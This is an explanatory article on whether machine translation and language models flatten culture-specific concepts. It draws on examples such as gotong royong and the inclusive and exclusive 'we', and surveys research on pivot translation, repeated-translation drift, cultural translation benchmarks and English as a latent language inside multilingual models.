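# Conceptual homogenization through machine translation and language models

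## Concepts, languages and the reach of a few models

Conceptual homogenization occurs when the concepts that different communities use to think and argue become more alike. People have blamed it on empires, school systems, television and the spread of English. Some now also suspect language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Model mediation, in which a language model translates, drafts, rewrites or summarizes what people communicate to each other, has become ordinary within a few years. A few companies provide most of it, and they trained most of their models mainly on English text. The worry is that concepts specific to one language will lose their particular meaning when models translate or rewrite them, or will slowly fall out of use.

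A culture-specific concept is one that a community readily names and uses but that has no ready equivalent in another language. The Indonesian *gotong royong* is an example. The entry *gotong royong* in the thesaurus of KITLV, a Dutch institute for the study of Southeast Asia and the Caribbean, defines it as mutual help and co-operation, especially in local communities, but repeats the Indonesian where it should list foreign equivalents. A Javanese dictionary of 1938 gave the core sense as several people carrying something large and heavy together, according to *On the Thought of 'Gotong royong'*, a study of Indonesian nationalism, and a few years later the Japanese occupiers used the idea as an instrument of rule. Bowen (1986), in *On the Political Construction of Tradition*, traced how Indonesians came to use the concept to argue about authority, what villages are like and when the state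 may demand labour.

Suppose that the head of a neighbourhood writes that there will be gotong royong on Sunday to clear the drains, and a translation program renders the term as "cooperation". The English reader learns that people will work together, but not that they are neighbours who expect the help to be returned some day, that staying at home might call for an excuse, or that an older resident may think of officials calling up unpaid labour. "Cooperation" also describes two firms sharing a patent. "Mutual assistance" is closer, and a sentence of explanation closer still. The loss therefore comes from the short rendering, and the example does not depend on the philosophers' dispute over whether some concepts are strictly untranslatable. If the message is then translated from English into Turkish, nothing in the English will restore what is missing.

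### Style, concepts and opinions

Homogenization is a decrease in differences, and the term is vague unless one specifies which differences. Homogenization of style means that texts become more alike in word choice, sentence length, tone and layout. Homogenization of concepts means that people come to draw the same distinctions and make the same associations. Homogenization of opinion means that they come to hold the same things true or right.

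Style, concepts and opinions can easily become uniform independently of one another. A model that polishes a thousand Indonesian petitions into the same courteous register has flattened their style, but every petition may still invoke gotong royong in its full sense. Translators with very different English styles could all render the phrase as "cooperation". People can also share a concept and still disagree, as in the disputes that Bowen described, where the parties had the phrase in common but disagreed about what it entitled the state to ask. And two people can vote the same way for reasons that neither would accept from the other. There may well be causal links between the levels, since a concept that nobody has a word for is harder to use in an argument, but that hypothesis needs its own test and doesn't justify treating a result about style as a result about thought.

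Studies also differ in the instruments they use. Researchers can measure style by counting words and opinion by asking survey questions. Many studies instead use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, built so that similar texts get similar lists. If the embeddings of a set of essays move closer together, the essays have become more alike in some way, but the similarity could be in their phrasing, topic or conclusions.

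Concepts are the hardest of the three to measure, because often only a reader who knows the culture will notice an error. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can spot cultural errors, has a category for mistakes of connotation. One example is a passage with a Javanese setting in which the scent of jasmine is "typically a harbinger of peace". According to the benchmark's explanation, people in Indonesian culture, especially Javanese culture, rarely associate a strong smell of jasmine simply with peace. The passage includes the Indonesian words for grandfather and pavilion, so a word count would not reveal the error.

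### How far word meanings differ

If words in different languages mostly labelled the same concepts, gotong royong would be a rare exception and there would be few conceptual differences to erase. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, tested this assumption with 1,010 common meanings in 41 languages from ten language families. They represented each word by an embedding, a list of numbers computed from that language's own Wikipedia so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists.

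To compare English "beautiful" with French "beau", they took the hundred words nearest to "beautiful" and checked whether their French translations were correspondingly close to "beau". The closest English neighbours include "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities to "beautiful" of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. Their French translations have similarities to "beau" of only 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The alignment of the pair is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions of comparison. A value of 1 would mean that the two words have the same pattern of relative similarity to their neighbours.

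Number words, words for time and close kinship terms had the highest alignments, between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" reached 0.42, "dog" 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "water" 0.28, while "move" reached only 0.14 and "branch" 0.12. The low figures partly reflect the limits of the method, since English compared with itself, using embeddings from two different bodies of text, averages only 0.53. By this measure, the meaning of "food" is nearly as similar across languages as the average word's is between two bodies of English text, while the meaning of "branch" is much less similar.

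Individual scores deserve little weight because they correlate only weakly with people's ratings, at 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English word pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. The overall pattern is much harder to attribute to noise, because languages align better when the societies that speak them share more of 92 non-linguistic cultural traits, even after controlling for common ancestry and distance. Culture, history and geography together account for about 36 percent of the variation.

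Thompson and colleagues chose words that are in principle easy to translate, so their sample included nothing like gotong royong, and the differences they found are probably smaller than those for culture-specific concepts. They also found no link between alignment and how concrete a word is. But Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found that abstract meanings varied more than concrete ones, using Wikipedia text in 35 languages and English essays by 38,500 native speakers of those languages. The disagreement is unresolved, but if Lewis and colleagues are right, languages differ most in their words for obligation and value, and translating those words carelessly does the most harm.

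In a larger survey with a quite different method, *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) compared emotion words through colexification, the use of one word form for several concepts. The Persian word *ænduh*, for example, covers both grief and regret, and a word in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, covers grief and anxiety. They used a database of 2,474 languages to build a network for each of 20 language families, linking any two of 24 emotion concepts that languages in the family express with one word. They then tested whether the concepts form the same clusters from family to family, using an index on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is identity. Emotions averaged 0.09, while colours, analysed the same way, averaged 0.35. A stricter analysis, restricted to pairs of clusters that resembled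 each other more than expected by chance, raised the averages to 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours.

Among Austronesian languages, the family that includes Indonesian, anger is grouped with hate, badness and pride, and some of these languages use a single word for pity and love. In the Nakh-Daghestanian family of the Caucasus, anger is grouped with envy. Nearly everywhere, though, the clusters separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions and calm from agitated ones. Someone whose language has one word for grief and anxiety may still tell the two apart, so the 0.09 does not measure how differently people feel. Thompson and colleagues also found that their own measure accounted for 6.5 times as much of the variance in the Dutch–English ratings as a colexification measure did.

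Jackson and colleagues also found that language families that are geographically closer have more similar emotion vocabularies (the correlation between distance and similarity is −0.26), which they attribute to contact and common ancestry. Contact was making concepts more alike long before language models existed.

### How a language model is made

Training has two main stages. In the first, called pre-training, the developer collects trillions of words and cuts them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the actual next token. Formally, it minimizes the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). Because this is an average over tokens, a language that supplies one token in a thousand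 contributes about a thousandth of it. The model may still learn how Indonesians use gotong royong, but better predictions of English text can lower the average far more.

A pre-trained model continues text and does little else reliably. To turn it into an assistant, the developer first trains it to imitate good sample answers. Then, typically, people choose the better of two answers, a second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also use ratings by other models, and tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Because the score is usually a single number, if raters from two cultures disagree about which answer is more polite or more just, it will tend to favour the view of whichever group supplied more of the ratings. Narrowness can therefore come from the pre-training text or from the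 ratings, and correcting one does not correct the other.

Machine translation used to have its own technology. Google Translate started in 2006 with statistics about short phrases and switched to neural networks in 2016 (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). It now uses Gemini, the same family of models that drafts emails and answers questions.

### The scale of model mediation

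More than a billion people a month use Google to translate around a trillion words, according to Yao, or under a thousand words each. The service covers almost 250 languages. Less than 1 percent of the possible language pairs include English, but all eight of the common pairs Yao lists do, from English–Spanish to English–Malayalam. She gives each pair as English to the other language. If that order shows the direction of translation, the most common translations carry English concepts into languages such as Indonesian and Turkish, and the loss of Indonesian concepts in translation into English is the smaller effect.

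Google's users mostly request translations themselves, whereas the social network X now translates posts automatically. It turned this on for all users worldwide in April 2026, using its own model, Grok, Social Media Today reported. Readers can turn it off in a menu, but those who leave it on see Grok's wording first.

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. The language figure covers adults on individual plans and excludes company accounts.

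We can't calculate from these numbers what share of human communication passes through a model, because some uses, such as asking ChatGPT how to descale a kettle, don't involve communicating with another person. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up 77 percent of ChatGPT use in June 2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, and about two thirds of the writing requests were for editing, translating or summarizing text that the user had supplied. Those requests come closest to mediating between people, but nobody knows how much of the resulting text reaches another reader. We also can't tell from the totals what the messages were about. The phrase that people most often put into Google Translate is "thank you", with "I love you" also near the top. Even "I love you" may change meaning in translation,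 since Jackson and colleagues began by asking whether English "love", Turkish *sevgi* and Hungarian *szerelem* mean the same thing.

How concentrated chatbot use appears depends partly on whether mobile apps are counted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together reach practically everyone who uses a chatbot website in the 37 countries covered by the OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), and the share of the population visiting those sites rose from 18 to 28 percent in the year to January 2026. ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from about 76 percent in June 2025 to about 53 percent in May 2026, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). By then Gemini had reached 27 or 28 percent and Claude close to 9. Claude's visits grew by 24 percent from September to October, against 2 percent for ChatGPT, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).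 With mobile apps included, the marketing firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had over 81 percent of September's sessions across six chatbots and that no rival reached 10 percent, as reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). China is an exception, with the domestic model DeepSeek in the lead, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT threatens to kick Google out of the AI search game*.

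The relevant measure for homogenization is the chance that two randomly chosen conversations went to the same provider, which is the sum of the squares of the providers' shares. It is about 36 percent on Similarweb's figures for May and about two thirds on Graphite's for September. Both are high compared with publishing or translation. Neither figure includes models built into other companies' software, and conversations with the same provider can still produce different answers.

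### What to compare it with

A baseline is the similarity we would expect if no homogenization had taken place. For model mediation, the sensible baseline is what the same people would have done without the models. Concepts also changed in translation without models, and at least one human scholar made much the same substitution that people now fear from machines. *On the Thought of 'Gotong royong'* points out that a 1937 Dutch book on Indonesia's unwritten law used *wederkeerig hulpbetoon*, Dutch for "mutual help", instead of *gotong royong*.

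Ten years ago, an Indonesian engineer writing to a colleague in Ankara probably wrote in English and had to choose the English words herself. A model that lets her write in Indonesian might lose more of her meaning than she did, or less. Foreigners never read most notices about clearing the drains, so even the translation "cooperation" gives them more than they had before. But if contact makes concepts more alike, as the results on emotion words suggest, much more translation could narrow the differences between communities even if every translation were perfect. A simple comparison of texts from before and after 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, could not separate this effect from distortion by the models or from the spread of English, which was already under way.

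Human translators also disagreed with one another. They have translated gotong royong as "mutual assistance", "mutual help", "cooperation" and "communal work", and a reader who saw several of these could infer that they referred to the same Indonesian concept. A single model may choose better than the average translator but make the same choice nearly every time. A fair test would give the same Indonesian messages to a dozen translators, to bilinguals writing directly in English, and to a model run a dozen times. It would measure how much meaning each version loses and how much the versions within each group differ.

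## Translation through English

Pivot translation means translating between two languages by way of a third, the pivot language, which today is usually English. A message from an Indonesian to a Turk can lose *gotong royong* even though neither of them uses English, because the translation may pass through it. People used pivot translation long before computers. When Hernán Cortés dealt with Nahuatl speakers in Mexico, the interpreter Gerónimo de Aguilar translated his Spanish into Mayan. A second interpreter, Malintzin, translated the Mayan into Nahuatl, so she could pass on only what Aguilar had put into Mayan.

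Machine pivoting works the same way. To translate Indonesian into Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, one system translates the Indonesian into English and another translates the English into Tagalog. The second system receives only the English, so it can't use the original Indonesian to resolve ambiguities.

Developers adopted this method because it needs far fewer systems. Among *n* languages there are *n*(*n* − 1) directions of translation, and direct translation used to require a separate system for each. Translating through English requires only 2(*n* − 1) systems, one into English and one out of it for every other language. For 250 languages, about as many as Google Translate covers, that means 498 systems instead of 62,250. The supply of training data mattered at least as much. The older systems learned from texts that people had already translated, and there are many more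 of these between Indonesian and English than between Indonesian and Tagalog. Translating through English was therefore often more accurate than translating directly with a system trained on few texts.

Both reasons have weakened, since a single model can now handle many directions. Meta built M2M-100 to translate directly between any two of 100 languages, and NLLB-200 between any two of 200. A general-purpose language model can also translate directly on request, with the Indonesian original still in its input while it produces the Tagalog, though it may work partly in English internally. Products may still send rarer language pairs through English, and users usually can't tell. In *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone*, Saba and Skiena (2025) had models translate sentences through a series of languages, sometimes returning to English at every step and sometimes never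 using it. They used the results to train a program that scores translations, and did not compare how much meaning each route lost.

### What "we" leaves out

Indonesian has two words for "we": *kita*, which includes the person addressed, and *kami*, which excludes them. If the head of the neighbourhood writes that *kita* will clear the drains on Sunday, the reader is expected to help, but if the word is *kami*, the reader is not. The English sentence "We will clear the drains on Sunday" fits both. Tagalog makes the same distinction, with *tayo* as the inclusive form and *kami* as the exclusive, so anyone translating the English into Tagalog has to choose between them with only the surrounding text as a guide.

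Information theory gives a way to measure the loss. Let X be the Indonesian pronoun, Y the English text and Z the Tagalog text. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about the pronoun beforehand and H(X|Y) is what remains after reading the English, both in bits. If the Tagalog system works from the English alone, the three form a chain X → Y → Z, and the data-processing inequality applies:

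I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

However good the system that translates into Tagalog, its output cannot contain more information about the Indonesian pronoun than the English did.

Suppose that *kita* and *kami* are equally likely, so that H(X) is 1 bit. If the context gives no help, the English is the same in both cases, so I(X;Y) is zero and the whole bit is lost. The Tagalog will have the right pronoun half the time, by chance. Now suppose that the rest of the English lets a careful reader guess correctly 90 percent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so about 0.53 bits survive.

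Accuracy of 90 percent preserves only about half the information because tossing a coin would already give 50 percent. This figure assumes that every sentence offers equally strong hints. If the context instead makes the answer clear in four sentences out of five and gives no clue in the fifth, the guesses are still right 90 percent of the time, but 0.8 bits survive.

The ceiling set by the inequality depends on what the English contains, and English can express the distinction. "We will clear the drains, but you needn't come" conveys the full bit of information. As with "cooperation" for *gotong royong*, the loss comes from the customary short rendering. Giving the Tagalog system the Indonesian original as well would also remove the ceiling, because Z would no longer depend on X only through Y. Direct translation removes it in the same way, though a direct system can still choose the wrong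 word.

Translation through English can erase the distinction between formal and familiar forms of "you". German has *Sie* and *du*, French has *vous* and *tu*, and English has only "you". If a firm uses *Sie* in 80 percent of its German letters and *du* in the rest, a system that translates the English versions into French and always picks *vous* will be right 80 percent of the time. Its output will carry none of the 0.72 bits of information in the German writer's choice of pronoun, even though its accuracy looks respectable, because every letter comes out formal. Real letters do contain hints, such as a first name in the greeting, and a good system will use them.

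Languages can mark formality in verbs as well as pronouns. *Translating the Untranslatable* (Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a short Japanese exchange in which one person asks "Are you going?" with a formal verb and the other answers "Yes, I'll go" with an informal one. A Japanese reader can infer something about their relationship from this difference. The English doesn't show it, so someone translating the English into Korean, which also marks formality in its verbs, would have to guess the relationship.

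Bits do not measure importance. The bit in *kita* is sometimes trivial and sometimes the whole point of the notice. The inequality also holds for *gotong royong*, but no one can calculate a figure in bits because there is no agreed list of its possible meanings, let alone their probabilities.

### Translating again and again

Text often goes through a model more than once. For example, one person translates a post into English, another has it summarized, and a third has the summary translated into Thai. The data-processing inequality applies to chains of any length, so information about the original cannot increase unless someone consults the original again. The inequality does not determine how quickly any loss occurs, so that has to be measured.

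In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this on 450 English passages of 100 to 200 words from news articles, books and film scripts. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translated each passage into another language and back a hundred times. The researchers measured factual accuracy by having each version split into single claims, which a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked against the original. Accuracy fell only slightly through French, German and Dutch, and fell most through Thai. On news articles, it fell roughly five times as steeply through Thai as through French with both models.

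One article reported that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After Llama had translated the article into Thai and back ten times, it reported that a bus had been fined $50,000. After a hundred times, it reported that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation following an explosion and a collision with a large rock. A more restrictive prompt and controlling the temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses words, reduced such distortion but did not eliminate it.

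Switching models during repeated translation can lower quality further. Saba and Skiena tracked 300 sentences and found that quality fell early and then levelled off when one model did every translation, but fell fastest when three models alternated. Mohamed and colleagues had more mixed results when they combined Llama and Mistral. The combination did slightly worse than either model alone when translating through French, but it did better than Mistral and worse than Llama when translating through Thai.

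All of this is drift, the movement of a text away from its original. Homogenization requires convergence, in which texts that started out different become more alike. The lorry story drifted a long way, but there is no reason to think it became more like the other news stories. Texts could each drift in a different direction and end up more varied than they began.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, tested whether repeatedly processing a text settles into a fixed or repeating output. They fed each output back in as the next input, with no memory of earlier versions, mostly asking the model to rephrase a sentence. When the model always took the most probable next token, the chains soon fell into loops. For example, Qwen2.5-7B kept alternating between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the choice of token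 involved some randomness, as in ordinary chatbot use, most chains did not settle. GPT-4o-mini rephrased 450 sentences 500 times each, and in the last 50 steps 66 to 76 percent of the chains, depending on the kind of text, still produced at least one sentence that had not appeared before. In round-trip translation, GPT-4o-mini produced a greater variety of sentences than Google Translate, which almost always gives the same output for the same input.

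But a loop between "begin" and "start" preserves the meaning perfectly well, and a chain that never repeats itself may be wandering among paraphrases of a single bland idea. The number of distinct sentences in one chain doesn't settle whether chains with different starting points approach each other. The theory is of some help here. Geng and colleagues prove a form of the data-processing inequality for two collections of sentences that go through the same process:

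D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

In this formula, X and Y are the probabilities of the sentences in each collection, P contains the probabilities that the model turns any given sentence into any other, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Passing both collections through the same model can't increase the divergence between them, but it need not reduce it to zero, because different sentences can end up in separate loops. An experiment on homogenization would start with many different notices about drains and test whether the translated versions become harder to tell apart, which neither of these studies did.

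For everyday communication, the first round trip matters much more than the hundredth. The distinction between *kita* and *kami* can be lost in the first translation into English, and any later translation then has to rely on a guess about which word was used.

### Tests on culture-specific language

Direct translation removes the English bottleneck, but a model must still express things that the target language has no word for. *On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (Wang and Di, 2026) is the closest test of this, because it studied translation from Chinese into Japanese with no English text in between. Eight language models translated 500 passages from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the eighteenth-century Chinese novel, with 100 each on nature, religion, material objects, figurative language and social life. Sixteen Chinese and Japanese evaluators, half students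 and half professors, scored these versions and a published translation by Ito Sohei without being told which was which.

The models averaged 3.64 out of 5, compared with 4.27 for Ito. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 3.89. The models did best on material objects (3.87) and worst on social life (3.40), because social life depends so much on etiquette and on who is speaking to whom. More than 80 percent of translations used a single strategy, most often domestication, which adapts the text to what is normal in the reader's own culture. The alternative, foreignization, keeps the strangeness of the original.

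One of the passages calls a sought-after person a *xiangbobo*, literally a fragrant steamed bun. Ito kept a hot bun in the Japanese and added in brackets that it means a popular person. None of the eight models, which came from five companies, kept the bun. Three wrote that he had become popular, two used the same Japanese idiom for someone in great demand, and the other three each used one of two other stock expressions of that kind. All eight got the sense right, but their shared loss of the image is closer to homogenization than anything in the repeated-translation experiments. However, this is only one example, and Wang and Di chose it because it illustrates the problem.

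Ito sets a higher standard than the translators whom a model would replace, because he worked on his translation for nearly fifty years and revised it four times. The student evaluators had also helped to assemble the passages, and some may have recognized his version. If so, this does not seem to have raised their readability score for it, which was 3.70, compared with 4.52 from professors. Students wanted a text that was easy to follow, while professors wanted language that sounded right for an old novel and marked down models for being too colloquial.

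Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Worlds*, have a name for what happened to the bun. Their benchmark, CulT-Eval, contains 7,959 Chinese sentences with English translations. GPT-5 picked out candidate sentences, and human annotators checked them, marked the culture-specific expression in each and wrote a one-sentence explanation of it. The researchers sort errors into seven types:

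- omission
- literal translation that misses the sense
- choice of the wrong sense
- neutralization
- a misleading substitute from the target culture
- a change in politeness or social relations
- added explanation that goes beyond the source

Neutralization replaces a term with a generic expression that keeps its general function but loses its specific features. Translating *gotong royong* as "cooperation" is a clear example.

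Han and colleagues found that fluent translations often failed to convey culture-specific expressions. Language models did better than dedicated translation systems but were still unreliable. More troubling, the scores that developers use to improve translation only partly matched human judgments of whether a translation had conveyed the expression. BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference version, had a correlation of only 0.30 with those judgments. COMET, a model trained to predict human ratings, reached 0.45. Both scores fall when a translation omits an expression, but when it substitutes a neutral one, BLEU barely falls and COMET falls only somewhat. Developers who optimize for these scores therefore have little incentive to preserve culture-specific expressions.

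The researchers' own metric reached 0.68. It uses a language model as judge, which first checks whether the translation conveys the right meaning and scores it zero if it doesn't. In a separate test on translations by one model, the metric's correlation with human judgments was 0.88, but it fell to 0.62 when the judge wasn't given the written explanation of the expression. The judge's training did not make up for the missing explanation, which is discouraging for any language whose expressions nobody has yet explained in writing.

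Human translators also lose imagery, even in this benchmark. One item is a Chinese proverb about a good horse that won't turn back to graze on old grass. The reference translation, which serves as the standard, is "A good man never looks back once he has moved on". It omits the horse and the grass, so a model's translation that kept them would share fewer words with the reference.

Most of Google Translate's common pairs may translate from English into another language, and Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) tested that direction in *Be My Cheese?*. They had seven language models translate five English marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers of each language scored the results from 0 to 3. Whole emails averaged 1.68, with GPT-5 highest at 2.10 and the small open model Aya Expanse 8B lowest at 1.09. The raters also scored 25 marked phrases. Puns averaged 1.45, idioms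 1.65, culture-specific concepts 2.19 and holidays 2.20. Models often translated the pun "Will you brie mine?", the subject line of a Valentine's Day email, as "be my cheese".

The good score for concepts is limited evidence that culturally specific ideas translate well, since the 13 phrases in that category include "birthday present", "Happy Birthday" and "Zoom call", which are much less culturally specific than *gotong royong*. The study had no human translations for comparison, and raters agreed only moderately, least of all about puns. More importantly, a failed translation out of English doesn't make concepts more alike. If a Swahili speaker can't understand a translated American pun about cheese, the pun hasn't spread. Translation out of English would make concepts more alike if it worked so well that readers adopted the American ideas, or if the translations displaced local ways of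 writing such emails, but Van Doren and colleagues measured neither effect.

The newest model in these three tests was GPT-5.1, from late 2025, and current models may well score higher. But a higher overall score could come with more domestication, because readers reward fluent adaptation.

### When there is no equivalent

Bremerman and colleagues distinguish six ways to translate a word like the Spanish *sobremesa*, the time people spend talking at the table after a meal, and apply them all to a sentence about people who enjoyed a long *sobremesa*. The translator can borrow the word ("a long sobremesa") or annotate it by keeping the Spanish and explaining it in brackets. Adaptation replaces the word with something familiar ("a long after-dinner chat"), a paraphrase restates its meaning in plain words, and a calque translates its parts literally ("a long over-table"). The translator can also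 offer options, which suits cases like *kita* and *kami* better than *sobremesa*.

The choice matters for homogenization because only some of these methods can add to the reader's concepts. A translator working for Australians could turn the Sunday *gotong royong* into a "working bee", their term for a day when volunteers get a job done together. The term fits well and readers would understand it at once, but they would take it for something they already knew, and would learn nothing of the obligation to return the help or the history of officials demanding it. Borrowing and annotation can give English a new concept, as happened with feng shui, but they take more effort to read.

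To find out which translation methods readers prefer, Bremerman and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate 2,600 sentences in Spanish and Japanese, covering 13 kinds of difficulty, from puns to historical references. The model then translated each sentence into English seven times, once with each method and once with no special instructions. Bilingual people ranked the seven versions of a sample of these sentences. On average they liked annotation best and borrowing least, although borrowing did better for customs. Adaptation did fairly well for Spanish but came last for Japanese. Annotation became more popular when the researchers asked people to imagine reading a textbook, and less popular when they asked them to imagine a film. The version with no special instructions became less popular in both settings.

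The rankings may not reflect the preferences of readers who need a translation, because the rankers were bilingual. They already knew what the original meant, and with seven versions side by side, the annotated one would naturally look the most complete. Someone who needs the translation and sees only one version might find the brackets a nuisance. The rankings therefore don't establish that the models in the Chinese–Japanese test, which mostly adapted, went against readers' preferences.

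In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) tested how much a translation improves when users tell the model what kind they want. They had GPT-4.5 translate five emails from an American employee to a supervisor into Japanese, using three prompts. The first just asked for a translation. The second told the model to act as an experienced business translator and explained that the recipient was a Japanese supervisor. The third added an account of Japanese business etiquette. Fifty native speakers rated how appropriate each email was on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average ratings for the three prompts were 5.52, 5.72 and 5.83, respectively. Both longer prompts scored significantly higher than the first, but the difference between the two could have been chance.

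The prompts changed some features of the emails much more than others. With the plain prompt, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added an honorific. Naming the recipient's background was enough to switch it to family names, and the etiquette instructions added job titles. Directness barely changed, though it is supposed to be one of the great differences between American and Japanese business writing.

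These prompts called for adaptation, which can alter what the sender said. In one email, the employee asks for two more days to finish a report because a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The translation made with the etiquette instructions adds a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". This is a polite way to soften a request in Japanese, but it also admits fault, which the American never did. The raters didn't see the English, so their scores could not reflect the change. Tenzer and colleagues therefore show that a sentence or two of context makes a translation more acceptable to its readers, but not that it preserves what was particular to the original.

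The better evidence for preservation is that GPT-4o could produce annotated translations when given a few examples, and that bilinguals preferred them to its usual output. A user could tell a model to keep any Indonesian term without a close equivalent and explain it briefly, but somebody has to know to ask. The Indonesian who writes the notice may never see the English, and the reader who sees "cooperation" has no reason to suspect that the original word meant more. The model would therefore have to identify such terms without being asked. In a small test by Bremerman and colleagues, a model became better at recognizing untranslatable sentences when it was given examples from their dataset.

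## English inside multilingual models

When a chatbot answers an Indonesian question in Indonesian, English may still play a part in its internal processing. Researchers who examine a model's internal states while it writes French or Chinese often find English words there. They use the term "latent language" for the language these states appear to resemble. If a model's latent language is usually English, a conversation entirely in Indonesian might still depend on English concepts, and direct translation would protect Indonesian concepts less than it seems to.

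### Reading a model partway through

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, often 30 or more. For each token it keeps a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers, which each layer adjusts using the states of the earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state *h* of the latest token by a matrix *W*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

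p = softmax(W h)

For a single token t, with w(t) as its row of W, this means:

p(t) = exp(w(t) · h) / the sum of exp(w(s) · h) over all tokens s

The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies the formula to the hidden state from an intermediate layer to show which token would come out if the model stopped there. Suppose that at some layer the English token "water" scores 4, the French "eau" scores 3, and everything else scores too low to matter. The probability of "water" is then e⁴/(e⁴ + e³), or 73 percent, and the lens shows "water". A few layers later "eau" may score higher, and the model writes "eau".

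Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, used the lens on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, while it continued the French sentence *Le bateau naviguait en douceur sur l'* ("The boat was sailing smoothly on the"). The model added *eau au calme du lac. Le soleil*, clumsy French for "calm water of the lake. The sun". The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in the layers before the French nouns appeared, but no English equivalents before the grammatical words *du* and *le*. In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own food, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the Dutch verb, so the model may also prepare some later words in English.

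### How much English the lens finds

The debate began with Llama-2, an older Meta model trained mostly on English text. In 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues gave it tasks with very short answers, such as translating one word, and used the lens to add up the probability of the tokens that could begin the answer in each language. English was prominent at intermediate layers even when the task didn't involve it. As Schut and colleagues describe it, Wendler's team nevertheless concluded that the model represents concepts in a language-neutral way that lies closer to English words than to words in other languages. Later work on models trained on a large share of Japanese text found Japanese in the middle layers instead, so the latent language seems to depend on the training data.

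Schut and colleagues moved from single words to whole sentences. They had four open models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the lens had shown the English equivalent of each word. For Mandarin, the share was 71 percent in Gemma-2-27B, 69 percent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B. By their count, the developers had trained these models on one, five, eight and 23 languages respectively, so the English share fell as the number of languages rose. Size does not explain the order, since Aya has half as many parameters as Llama. The Mandarin figures are also the cleanest, because "water" in the lens output for a Dutch sentence could be either English or Dutch.

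Nouns and verbs account for most of the English, as in the sentence about the boat. This matters for culture-specific concepts, which are also mostly expressed as nouns and verbs. The distinction between *kita* and *kami*, the inclusive and exclusive "we", is a different case. English text loses it because both words translate as "we", so counting English equivalents reveals little about it.

Finding an English word in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it. To test this, Schut and colleagues intervened with steering vectors, lists of numbers that they added to the hidden state to push the output towards a topic:

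h ← h + γv, where for example v = h(love) − h(hate)

The number γ sets the strength of the push. They computed such vectors for 72 words, using sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They counted a success when the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word in the requested language. Vectors from English sentences worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that vectors from all five languages should have worked about equally well if the representation were equally independent of every language.

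The argument is good but not conclusive. Models have seen far more English, so English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of the direction for "love", whatever language that direction belongs to. Another experiment by the same researchers found a good deal of sharing between languages. Blending the hidden states for "capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent in varying proportions barely reduced the model's accuracy and mainly changed the language of the answer, which leaned towards English. This suggests that a state contains one part for the fact and another for the language, and that researchers can vary them separately.

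### When the probes disagree

The logit lens, one of several probes for latent language, can only return tokens from the vocabulary. If a hidden state represented water independently of any language, the lens would still return a word for it, and the nearest word could well be English.

Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared three probes on the same hidden states. One was the ordinary logit lens. Another, the tuned lens, first uses a correction learned for each layer to predict the final state from the intermediate one. The third doesn't use the vocabulary. It uses a Gaussian mixture to model the region that each language's hidden states usually occupy, and estimates which region a new state falls in.

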